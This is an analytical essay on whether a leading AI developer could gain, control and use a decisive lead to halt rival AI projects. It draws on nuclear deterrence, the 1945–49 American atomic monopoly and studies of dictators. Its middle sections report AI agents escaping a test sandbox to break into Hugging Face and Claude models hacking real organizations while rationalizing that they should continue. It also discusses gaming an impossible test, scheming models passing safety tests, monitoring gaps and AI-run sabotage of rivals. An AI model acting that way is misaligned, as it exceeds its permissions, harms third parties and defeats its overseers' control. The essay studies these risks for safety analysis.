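A rival well behind the leader can also do serious damage. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A leader trying to dominate such rivals would have to protect its own systems and its allies' systems while disabling those of its rivals.

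### Nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons may be the largest obstacle to a decisive lead. Mutually assured destruction deters each side from attacking, because enough of the other's weapons would survive to destroy it. Even a leader with far better AI could not safely force a nuclear state to close its laboratories if that state was able and willing to retaliate.

Amodei doubts that a nuclear deterrent would hold against powerful AI, but the AI would have to work almost perfectly to remove it. Suppose a state has 100 hidden warheads and the leader in AI has a 99 per cent chance of disabling each one. If the chances are independent, the leader has only a 37 per cent chance of disabling them all. Even at 99.9 per cent for each warhead, there is a one in ten chance that at least one survives. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because the failures would share causes. A flaw in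 the launch system might let the leader disable every warhead at once, but one mistaken assumption about that system could leave them all working. The leader could not rehearse the attack on the real weapons, and its rival could keep moving them or building more.

Deterrence may prevent invasion better than it prevents sabotage. A government that would retaliate against an invasion might not start a nuclear war because a data centre kept breaking down, particularly if it couldn't prove who was responsible. A leader might therefore be able to stop rival AI projects secretly without being able to dominate the states that run them. This would fall short of Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. Someone could still accept it as enough for condition L, but would then have to ask under condition W whether secret interference would stop every project for as long as necessary.

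### What should change the estimate

| What to watch | Raises the chance of a decisive lead | Lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Research speed | One laboratory improves several times faster without more chips or staff | Gains slow down even as AI does more of the research |
| Rivals' response to a big jump | The gap is still growing a year later | Several rivals match the jump within weeks |
| Secrecy and security | The leader keeps its best systems private and can stop state-backed theft | Models leak, or rivals can copy them through paid access |
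| Who counts as one actor | A government merges the leading projects | Several independent companies stay close together |
| Physical power | AI sharply reduces the time needed to build weapons and factories | Production takes as long as before |
| Deterrence | The leader can reliably find and disable hidden weapons | Nuclear states make their weapons harder to find |

Ranking first is only weak evidence of a decisive lead, because every ranking has a leader, even when the competitors are almost equal. The order may also be uncertain. When GPT-5.5 Pro led Epoch AI's index with 161 points, the confidence interval for its score ran from 158 to 170. Some of that uncertainty affects all models alike, so comparisons between them are more precise than the interval suggests, but a lead of one or two points still means very little.

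A lead of eight points represents about six months of progress at the recent pace. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the rival remains six months behind, the lead would equal five years of progress at the recent pace. But it would give the leader very little advantage if the rival steals the model in the first week. In either case, the leader would still have to deal with the rival's nuclear weapons.

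## Whether the leader could control its AI and carry out the plan

An actor with a decisive lead would still have to use it competently. Condition K is easier to judge as four separate tests: the leader must keep its AI within its instructions, protect its models and methods from theft, recognize when its advantage is decisive, and carry out an untried intervention without making a fatal mistake. In 2026, AI companies provided a good deal of evidence on control, some on theft, and very little on the other two.

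If a leader had an 80 per cent chance of passing each of the four tests, and the results were independent, it would have a 41 per cent chance of passing them all. But an organization that is good at one of these things is probably good at the others. Suppose half of all possible leaders have a 95 per cent chance on each test and the other half have a 65 per cent chance. The average for each test is still 80 per cent, but the average chance of passing all four rises to about 50 per cent.

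### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can spend time on safety work only while it is ahead. Suppose a leader is four months ahead and needs six months of safety work before it can trust its next system. If it stops everything else and its rival carries on, the rival catches up after four months and is two months ahead when the leader finishes the safety work.

The leader can't use all four months either, because it needs some of its lead to stop the rival. If it must still be one month ahead when it acts, it has three months to do six months of work. It then has to work twice as fast, leave half the work undone, delay the rival, or persuade the rival to stop too.

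Some precautions use up much less of a lead than others. OpenAI's system for monitoring its models adds an estimated 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Even if that slowed all of a leader's research by a sixth, a four-month lead would last two years. Waiting uses up a lead faster, and METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, thinks a full investigation into why an AI misbehaved could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported.

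How much of its lead a developer loses by pausing also depends on whether rivals pause. If nobody else stops, a two-week pause uses up a little over a tenth of a four-month lead. OpenAI announced a pause in August 2026, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that this could put the two companies on different release schedules as both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

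### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious failure of control in these records happened during tests of how well OpenAI's models could hack. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

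Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's offices in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information from the investigators' account, but the investigators wrote that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

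The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They were trying to score well on a test that may have been partly impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the attack were among those 198. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating during training, which may have made them more likely to cheat in the tests.

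OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was using an improvised message board, and some agents had reached the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response still did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test | On-call staff let the test continue |
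| 4 to 7 July | An internal service crashed, and agents had taken control of it | The security team repaired it and the tests resumed |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the agents to the break-in of 11 to 13 July |

About eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the decision to stop. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) works out the sequence of events from a talk by OpenAI. He points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

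OpenAI already had tools that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used them on many of its training runs but not on these tests. It later estimated that the current version of the tools would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins.

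The three incidents came from six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The leader in a stabilization would use its AI on a very large scale, and at that rate a million similar runs would produce about 43 break-ins. This is not a forecast, because hacking tests are much more likely than ordinary work to lead to break-ins, but it shows that even a low failure rate can produce many failures when an actor runs millions of copies.

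Anthropic was also slow to find the problem. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to the company that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months and that Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. The review also missed some transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

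Anthropic also had to change its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had treated the real internet as a simulation in their written reasoning. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that this reasoning was biased. Claude Mythos 5 had considerable evidence that it was on the real internet, but interpreted that evidence in ways that justified carrying on. Anthropic admitted that it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about its beliefs. Anthropic's checks before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

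### Keeping models and plans secret

AI companies have only moderate defences against theft, and they sometimes leak secrets by accident. In March 2026, a badly configured system left nearly 3,000 of Anthropic's internal files open to the public, according to *What You Can Learn From Anthropic’s No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026). Five days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. Neither leak gave anyone a decisive AI. But a leader that wanted to surprise its rivals would also have to keep its plans secret, and a single misplaced document could reveal them.

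Anthropic began a large effort to improve its security in early April, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and stopped developing most new features. It also reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold its finished models. Most teams had met their targets by early summer. This is good evidence that a company can give up some speed for security, though it doesn't show that the new defences would keep out a determined government.

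A leader must also protect its secrets from its own AI. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke into its internal systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A company that loses control of its AI may also lose control of its models and methods, so whether a leader can control its AI affects whether it can prevent theft. For its newer Astra models, OpenAI has encrypted the copies it saves during training.

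### Failing at easy tasks, and stopping

Both companies failed at tasks far easier than stabilization. Keeping a test offline requires no new science, no hostile government was interfering, and the companies could stop the tests whenever they liked. They also had safeguards but failed to use them everywhere. OpenAI's monitors did not cover the hacking tests, and Anthropic had largely overlooked tests run by outside partners in its security drive. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another gap, which lasted eleven months. A leader trying to stop all dangerous AI development would have to apply many more safeguards in many more places, including some countries that did not want the leader there.

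However, both companies disclosed what had happened and stopped some of their work. For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI says it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. It also slowed the release of Astra. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning.

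OpenAI's staff must now also pause any activity that sets off one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If that rule had covered the alert of 27 June, the test would probably have stopped two weeks before the break-in. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold with ordinary safeguards, which were the instructions and software that surround them in ChatGPT.

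Some of the stops came before any public pressure. In February, Anthropic threw away three days of training after noticing that a model was learning to please its graders instead of doing the work properly. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of the tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model after seeing failures that its earlier tests had missed.

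These companies seem better at stopping than at noticing problems. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in with its own agents until nine days after it began. That delay wasn't catastrophic in July, but if AI were progressing ten times as fast, nine days would bring as much progress as three months do now. The pauses also lasted only weeks, and neither company faced a rival about to gain a decisive advantage.

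### Knowing when to act, and acting once

A leader may find it harder to recognize a decisive advantage than to gain one. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities, even after testing it with full access. To know that its advantage was decisive, a leader would need to understand its rivals' secret systems and defences as well as its own.

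Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that assessments of its abilities are often wrong, so two countries could each believe they would win a war. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence. A leader would have to predict those countermeasures before its rivals used them.

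Suppose, for illustration, that 20 out of 100 actors considering whether to act have a decisive advantage. If 90 per cent of those with the advantage recognize it, and 20 per cent of those without it wrongly think they have it, then 18 actors would be right to think they could win and 16 would be wrong. Condition K concerns only actors whose lead is real, so the 90 per cent is the relevant figure here. The 16 mistaken actors are an additional danger.

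The leader would probably ask its own AI to assess the plan's chances of success, and the biased reasoning that Anthropic found would be a serious problem for that assessment. An AI that had spent months preparing an operation might treat weak evidence as a reason to go ahead, and its written explanation might sound entirely sincere.

There is hardly any direct evidence on whether a leader could carry out the intervention. Anthropic's tests went wrong partly because two cooperating companies misunderstood who had arranged what, and a worldwide operation would involve many more organizations. The rule about pausing within 30 minutes would also be much less useful in such an operation. Staff can stop a test halfway with little harm, but if a leader stopped halfway through disabling a rival's data centres, the rival would know about the attack and still be able to respond.

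### From present models to superintelligence

The models are improving in some respects. In Anthropic's recreation of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. This suggests that better training helps. But the newer models took harmful actions only after writing that their environment was simulated, which it was, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do in the real world.

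OpenAI considers Astra its most aligned model yet, but eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that its written reasoning is harder to monitor. If companies have to rely more on how a model behaves in tests, it matters a great deal whether the model can tell it is being tested.

The worst case is an AI that is scheming, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers don't want. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a new system is scheming. Suppose also that an aligned system would pass the safety tests 99 per cent of the time, and a scheming one 90 per cent of the time because it can predict what the testers want to see. If the system passes, the chance that it is scheming falls only from 30 to 28 per cent. Repeating the tests would help little if the same deception worked every time.

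Tests of present models are more informative than tests of a superintelligence would be, because present models are worse at hiding what they do. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight in its four incidents, and OpenAI's agents left a great deal of incriminating text. A superintelligence might leave much less. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it a major warning shot that might be the last. Years of safe use would show that a company could manage systems it understood fairly well, but not that it could manage one able to find weaknesses that none of its staff could imagine.

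### Letting AI do the safety work

AI could improve a leader's chances by doing much of the alignment research. If AI does half of the six months of safety work ten times as fast and people do the rest at the usual speed, the work takes 3.3 months. That fits within a four-month lead, but not if the leader needs one of those months to act. If AI does three-quarters of the work, the total falls to just under two months.

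Anthropic describes one kind of alignment research as already practical to automate, and has built an agent that helps to correct unsafe behaviour in models. In a related experiment, Claude developed methods for reducing alignment failures, but Anthropic noted that these failures were narrower than those in its released models. Anthropic also measured success with imperfect tests and did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. These results suggest that faster progress on known problems is quite likely, but they are much weaker evidence that AI could align a system smarter than itself.

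Human review can also become a bottleneck. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Its automated system flagged suspicious tasks, but people had to decide what to do about them, and they sometimes wrongly dismissed the warnings. A leader with thousands of AIs doing research would have this problem on a much larger scale, since it would have to decide which of their results to trust before it had time to test them all.

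*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) warns that a company might unknowingly use scheming AI to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. Such an AI could make its successors loyal to its own goals while appearing to make them safer. The paper recommends testing for scheming before a company uses a system internally, and setting up a separate team and board to supervise that use. OpenAI has taken a step in this direction by requiring Astra models to pass an alignment check before internal use.

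The leader would do best to start this work early, with AI capable enough to be useful but too weak to deceive the leader reliably. Before relying on more ambitious research, the leader could ask for results that people or separate systems can check, such as demonstrations that a safety method fails. Yudkowsky's objection that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous still applies to the later stages. But if weaker systems could do most of the six months of work in advance, the leader would need to use much less of its lead to finish.

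## Whether a leader would act

A leader could have a decisive lead, reliable AI and a workable plan, and still not try to stop other developers. Condition A, the decision to act, depends on what the people in charge are willing to do, which capability indices and safety tests don't measure. The closest historical case is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

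### Why the owners of obedient AI might hold back

Seth Herd (2024) argues directly in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that the leader would probably hesitate. He thinks researchers can solve alignment, at least in the limited sense of making AI follow orders. He expects the first AGIs to follow orders because such AGIs seem easier to build than ones with good values of their own, and because their makers could still correct mistakes. The people who run AGI projects also tend to like power, and to prefer their own values to the average of humanity's.

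Herd assumes AI improves fairly slowly, so the first AGI could not destroy the world's GPUs with tiny machines. It would have to sabotage rival projects by breaking into their software, then monitor the world to prevent new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war, and he doubts its owners would dare to try. If they don't try, more and more people will own AGIs that can improve themselves, until somebody tells one to hide, build up its strength and take over. Herd compares this to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which whoever attacks first probably wins.

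He thinks humanity could survive for a while if only a handful of governments had such AIs, as it has with nine nuclear-armed states. If nine governments each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking in any year, the chance of at least one attack would be about 9 per cent in the first year and 84 per cent over twenty years. With three governments, the twenty-year chance would still be 45 per cent.

A commenter objected that if the first attacker wins, stopping everyone else can't be that hard, because a winning attack could also prevent new AIs. Herd replied that an intervention could succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people would put it off. The person who finally acted might be whoever minded the bloodshed least. If so, well-meaning leaders would be underrepresented among those who act.

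Some reasons for holding back are ordinary. Sabotaging a competitor's data centre is a serious crime in most countries, so a company's staff would risk prison, and any of them could refuse or report the plan. A government could make the operation legal at home, but the country it attacked might treat it as an act of war. A company could also lose customers and investors. An owner who asked an obedient AI how to prevent catastrophe might reject its drastic proposal and choose a milder one, even if the AI predicted that the milder one would fail.

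Doubt about the danger may matter even more. Suppose a leader believes that the chance of catastrophe is *c* if it does nothing, and that intervening would remove a share *w* of that risk. If the intervention has a chance *h* of causing an equally bad catastrophe itself, it reduces the total risk only when

*h* < *cw* / (1 − *c*(1 − *w*)).

If *w* is 60 per cent, a leader who puts *c* at 30 per cent could accept up to about a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one who puts *c* at 3 per cent could accept less than 2 per cent. Success with alignment might make a leader less likely to act, because a company whose own AI has behaved well for years may expect its rivals' AI to behave well too, and so have little reason to stop them.

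Herd became somewhat more hopeful within two days of publishing. He came to think the danger of letting AGI spread was so obvious that the first groups to control it would probably try to intervene, even at some risk. He imagines that talking to a superhuman AI will make the problem vivid to people who think about world politics. They would then declare a worldwide moratorium on AGI, enforce it with their own AGI and as little violence as possible, and share the benefits to win over other governments. He predicts this attempt in his summary but calls it a hope in his conclusion, and he asks readers to help him estimate how likely it is.

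### The offer America made

The destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 gave the United States vivid evidence of what its atomic bombs could do. The country had few more bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) gives a total of 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* gives higher figures of 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949.

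America first tried to use its position by making an offer. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented a plan to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, so that it would always know enough to recognize cheating. Violators would face swift punishment that no great power could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had once the system was working.

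The Soviet Union objected to the order of these steps as well as to losing its veto. It would have had to reveal its uranium supplies and research sites early, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because the United States could have collected the information and then abandoned the plan. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain.

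On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the main American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946). But the plan could not work without the Soviet Union, and within weeks it had no real chance of being adopted, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

The monopoly seems to have made the Americans less willing to compromise. Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes Baruch's view that "America can get what it wants if she insists on it". *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) reports that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led much of the work on an earlier, softer version of the plan, called the final one "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement". But a better offer would probably have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin was committed to building his own bomb from August 1945 and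 opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union.

Baruch's insistence on punishment had another weakness. Time's *Atomic Age* observed that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably also refuse to be punished, whatever it had signed. The plan could therefore work only if somebody would go to war over a violation, and the Americans had not shown that they would.

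### The war it refused to start

Many people did want to use or threaten force. Several senior air force generals favoured a preventive war, which means attacking a rival before it becomes dangerous. In 1949, the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities if it refused an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, also called for threatening war. Dialogue Review also includes the mathematician John von Neumann in this group.

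The idea reached the president through official channels. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes a report completed in December 1947 by a board of scientists and officers who had studied atomic tests in the Pacific. The board concluded that offensive measures would be the only generally effective defence against atomic attack, and that the armed forces had to be ready to strike before an enemy could do significant damage. The heads of the armed forces sent the report to President Truman with the relevant paragraphs marked, but told him the decision was political. Truman rejected the idea in his memoirs, writing that "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

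Zaidi and Dafoe think several things held the Americans back. The public was tired of war and wanted the troops home, and many officials considered a first strike contrary to American principles. Planners also did not know where many Soviet atomic sites were, and the Soviet army could probably have occupied Europe for at least a year. By the paper's rough estimates, a war would have killed millions of Soviet people, hundreds of thousands or even millions of people in allied countries, and tens of thousands of American troops.

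Even a successful bombing campaign might not have been decisive. A 1949 military study that Gentile describes estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry without breaking the people's will to fight. In 1950, after the American monopoly had ended, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* judged that American atomic weapons could strike a powerful blow, but that this alone would not improve the United States' position in the Cold War.

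American leaders also thought they had plenty of time. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, expected the Soviet Union to need another ten or twenty years. One war plan assumed that the monopoly would probably last until 1956. Many policymakers were so confident that they opposed developing a system to detect Soviet tests. But in 1944 two senior government scientists, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

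Some of the most prominent calls for war came after the opportunity had passed. In August 1950 the Secretary of the Navy, Francis Matthews, said the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, then recommended a preventive war in an interview and lost his post. Time's *Background For War* reported that people kept talking about preventive war even after Truman silenced official discussion. Zaidi and Dafoe find that public support grew appreciably only after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union could make its own bombs.

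### What AI would change

The American case is weaker evidence about condition A than it first appears, because that condition assumes a decisive lead and the ability to carry out the plan, and the United States probably had neither. It might have acted if it had known where every Soviet atomic site was and could have disabled them all in one night. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, in which one large shock could have changed the outcome.

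Some reasons for restraint would apply even to a leader that was sure to win. Voters may dislike starting a conflict, officials may think it wrong, and nearly everyone will prefer to wait if they think the lead will last. An AI leader may have only months to act, while the Americans had years. The shorter time makes complacency harder to excuse, but it also gives opinion less time to change, and American opinion took about five years to change.

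Another difference makes action more likely. A Soviet bomb was dangerous mainly if Soviet leaders decided to use it, and the threat of retaliation gave them a strong reason not to. Deterrence wouldn't prevent a rival from losing control of its AI by accident, so a leader that took this danger seriously would have a better reason to intervene than Truman had. But the leader would find it harder to convince other people, because everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while the case for AI catastrophe still rests largely on theory. The leader might also have to act against firms in its own country or in friendly ones, since private companies do most AI development.

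Dialogue Review's summary of Bostrom gives two reasons, besides an AI's possible willingness to gamble everything, why an AI system might act where a state did not. A single AI would not have to worry about splits, whereas a human faction that takes power with 60 per cent support may break up over what to do next. AI might also make the operation far less destructive. The article gives the hypothetical example of a country that could disarm every other without killing anyone or damaging anything.

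The argument from cost applies to any leader with AI that capable, including a government, but the arguments from unity and appetite for risk apply only if the AI makes the decision. An AI that follows orders, as Herd expects the first ones to, would still have to wait for a president or a company board to decide. An AI running as millions of copies also might not stay united.

### Restraining oneself and restraining others

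AI companies' public commitments mostly concern their own work. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI suggested a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Keeping this promise would help the other project gain a decisive lead and would remove one of its rivals without force. But OpenAI would decide whether the project deserved its help. When two companies are almost level, as Anthropic and OpenAI were in autumn 2026, each can easily believe that it is the safer one.

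The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026 dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This change makes a pause less likely in a close race, when pausing would put the company at the greatest disadvantage. It matters less for early stabilization, because the exception would not apply to a company with a decisive lead.

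Both companies did pause some work for a few weeks that summer. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, through outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination between the companies, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Neither company committed to stopping other developers.

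A government would have more power to stop dangerous development, but the American government showed little interest in doing so in 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026) that the president had ruled out holding the technology back. The accord he signed with six companies the same month was voluntary and dealt with their internal controls and outside auditors. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States had also announced a regular dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Such talks might eventually lead to an agreed halt, but they are not evidence that either country would impose one.

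Someone estimating P(A) should therefore give these promises little weight. A company that pauses for fear of doing harm may be especially reluctant to sabotage its competitors, while a government willing to attack foreign laboratories may let its own continue at full speed, much as the United States kept building atomic bombs while offering to give them up.

Suppose 60 per cent of possible leaders would restrain their own dangerous development, and 30 per cent of those leaders and 55 per cent of the others would stop everyone else. Then P(A) is 40 per cent, but more than half of the leaders who act would stop their rivals while carrying on with the same dangerous work themselves. Better evidence about A would be a government that had stated which foreign AI projects it would stop by force, and had given somebody the authority and the means to do it.

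## Whether the leader would be benevolent

A leader that stops everyone else's dangerous development may want to protect people, to rule them, or both. Its motives strongly affect N, the chance that the resulting world is not itself a catastrophe. But almost every leader claims to mean well, so outsiders need better evidence than the leader's word.

In this section, a benevolent leader is one that cares about other people, makes real sacrifices for them, lets them correct its mistakes, and gives up power when keeping it no longer protects anyone. Each of these traits leaves some evidence, but it is easy to mistake a weaker trait for the real one.

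| Part of benevolence | Good evidence | Weaker evidence that resembles it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | Treats people well who can neither help nor harm it | Is generous to voters, customers or allies |
| Willingness to bear costs | Has given up money or influence to protect others | Makes sacrifices that also bring good publicity |
| Openness to correction | Reverses decisions after criticism and keeps the critics in their jobs | Consults people without changing anything |
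| Willingness to give up power | Has handed over power that it could have kept | Promises to step down later |

A person can have some of these qualities without the others. Someone may sincerely care about humanity and work hard for it, but be so sure of what it needs that they would never let anyone overrule them. Such a leader might do a lot of good until they made their first serious mistake, which nobody else could correct.

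### Who ends up in control

Even if most people who might lead are benevolent, those who take control may not be. Suppose 80 out of 100 candidates are benevolent, and the other 20 are four times as likely to seize control if they get the chance. If 5 per cent of the benevolent candidates would seize control, that makes four people. Then 20 per cent of the others would, which also makes four. So only half of the people who seize control would be benevolent.

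More generally, if a share *b* of the candidates are benevolent and the others are *r* times as likely to seize control, the benevolent share of those who seize it is

*b* / (*b* + *r*(1 − *b*)).

When *r* is 10, the chance that the leader is benevolent falls to 29 per cent. To keep that chance at 80 per cent when *r* is 4, about 94 per cent of the candidates would have to be benevolent.

Several small biases could multiply to a factor of four. Some people want to run an AI company or a government, some of those succeed, and some of those would use the position to take control of everything else. If people who aren't benevolent are 1.6 times as likely to get through each of these three stages, they are about four times as likely to get through all three.

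But the bias could also run the other way. If fear of a catastrophe makes leaders act, benevolent ones may act more often, and with *r* at one half their share rises to 89 per cent. This kind of selection applies much less to an elected government whose companies happen to be ahead, because it did not seize its position, though politics has biases of its own.

### What dictators have done for growth

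A dictator is the nearest historical equivalent to a leader nobody can overrule. Economists have tried to measure how much difference dictators make, mostly by looking at economic growth. This is difficult because rulers often lose power when the economy is doing badly, so a change in growth may have caused the change of ruler rather than resulted from it.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got around this by studying leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. They compared economic growth in the five years before and after 57 of these deaths between 1945 and 2000. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about five leaders out of six, adds 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. For autocrats, the estimate is 2.1 points, enough to make a country about 50%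 richer after twenty years than it would otherwise have been. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. Among autocrats, the effects were strongest where there was no legislature or political party to restrain them.

This suggests that a ruler's personal qualities matter more when fewer people can block their decisions. It doesn't show that unrestrained rulers are usually bad, because growth was about as likely to fall after a leader's death as to rise. China's growth averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards, but growth in other countries fell after their leaders died. Jones and Olken also found that a leader's years in office did not predict the change in growth. This is mild evidence against the idea that long rule steadily makes people govern worse, since growth should then have improved more after the deaths of those who had ruled longest.

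Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether 661 autocrats in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 helped or harmed economic growth. They counted a ruler as good for growth if chance would produce such a high growth rate only 2.5 per cent of the time. By this standard 3.3 per cent of autocrats were good for growth, which is too close to 2.5 to rule out luck, while 6.8 per cent were bad for it by the equivalent standard. That is about 22 good autocrats and 45 bad ones, when chance alone would produce about 17 of each. The good ones seem mostly to have inherited their success, since growth in their first five or ten years was no higher than before they took over, whereas growth fell when the bad ones took over.

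A selfish ruler may want growth too, so Rizio and Skali treat the number of good autocrats as an upper limit on the number of benevolent ones. This seems too strong, because a benevolent ruler may be incompetent or unlucky, or may care more about health or religion than about income, and would then not be counted. Growth was also about 0.8 percentage points a year lower under autocrats in general, and whatever causes that would make more rulers look bad and fewer look good. The result is a good reason not to expect prosperity from unaccountable rulers, but it is much weaker evidence about their motives.

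Economists also disagree about whether leaders matter for economic growth. Rizio and Skali report that William Easterly and Steven Pennings, using a different statistical method, concluded that political leaders are unimportant for growth. If they are right, growth figures can't show much about rulers' characters.

All of these studies have a more basic limitation as evidence about AI, because every dictator in them needed other people. *Leader Value Added* points out that leaders of non-democratic countries usually rely on the support of various groups, which have to judge whether the leader is good for them. Rizio and Skali describe two theories of why some dictators govern well. In one, an elite can remove a badly performing dictator without losing its own power. In the other, the dictator owns a large part of the economy and gets richer when it grows.

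If a leader's AI systems did all the work and all the fighting, no elite could remove it and it would have little to gain from a healthy and educated population, so it would lack both of these reasons to govern well. But it would not need to steal from anyone the way Mobutu did in Zaire, where he built up a fortune of about $5 billion. How people lived would depend almost entirely on what the leader wanted for them. If Jones and Olken are right that individual leaders matter more when they face fewer restraints, outcomes under such leaders should vary more than under past dictators, but their results don't show whether the average would be better or worse.

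### What power does to people who did not seek it

Rulers may be bad because power attracts bad people or because it makes good people worse. Growth figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but experiments can test the second on its own because the researchers decide who gets power.

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) appointed some participants as leaders and let them decide how much real money they and their followers would earn. Leaders could take more for themselves, but for every five units they gained, their followers lost six, so the group became poorer. The researchers gave some leaders more power by varying the number of followers and options they had.

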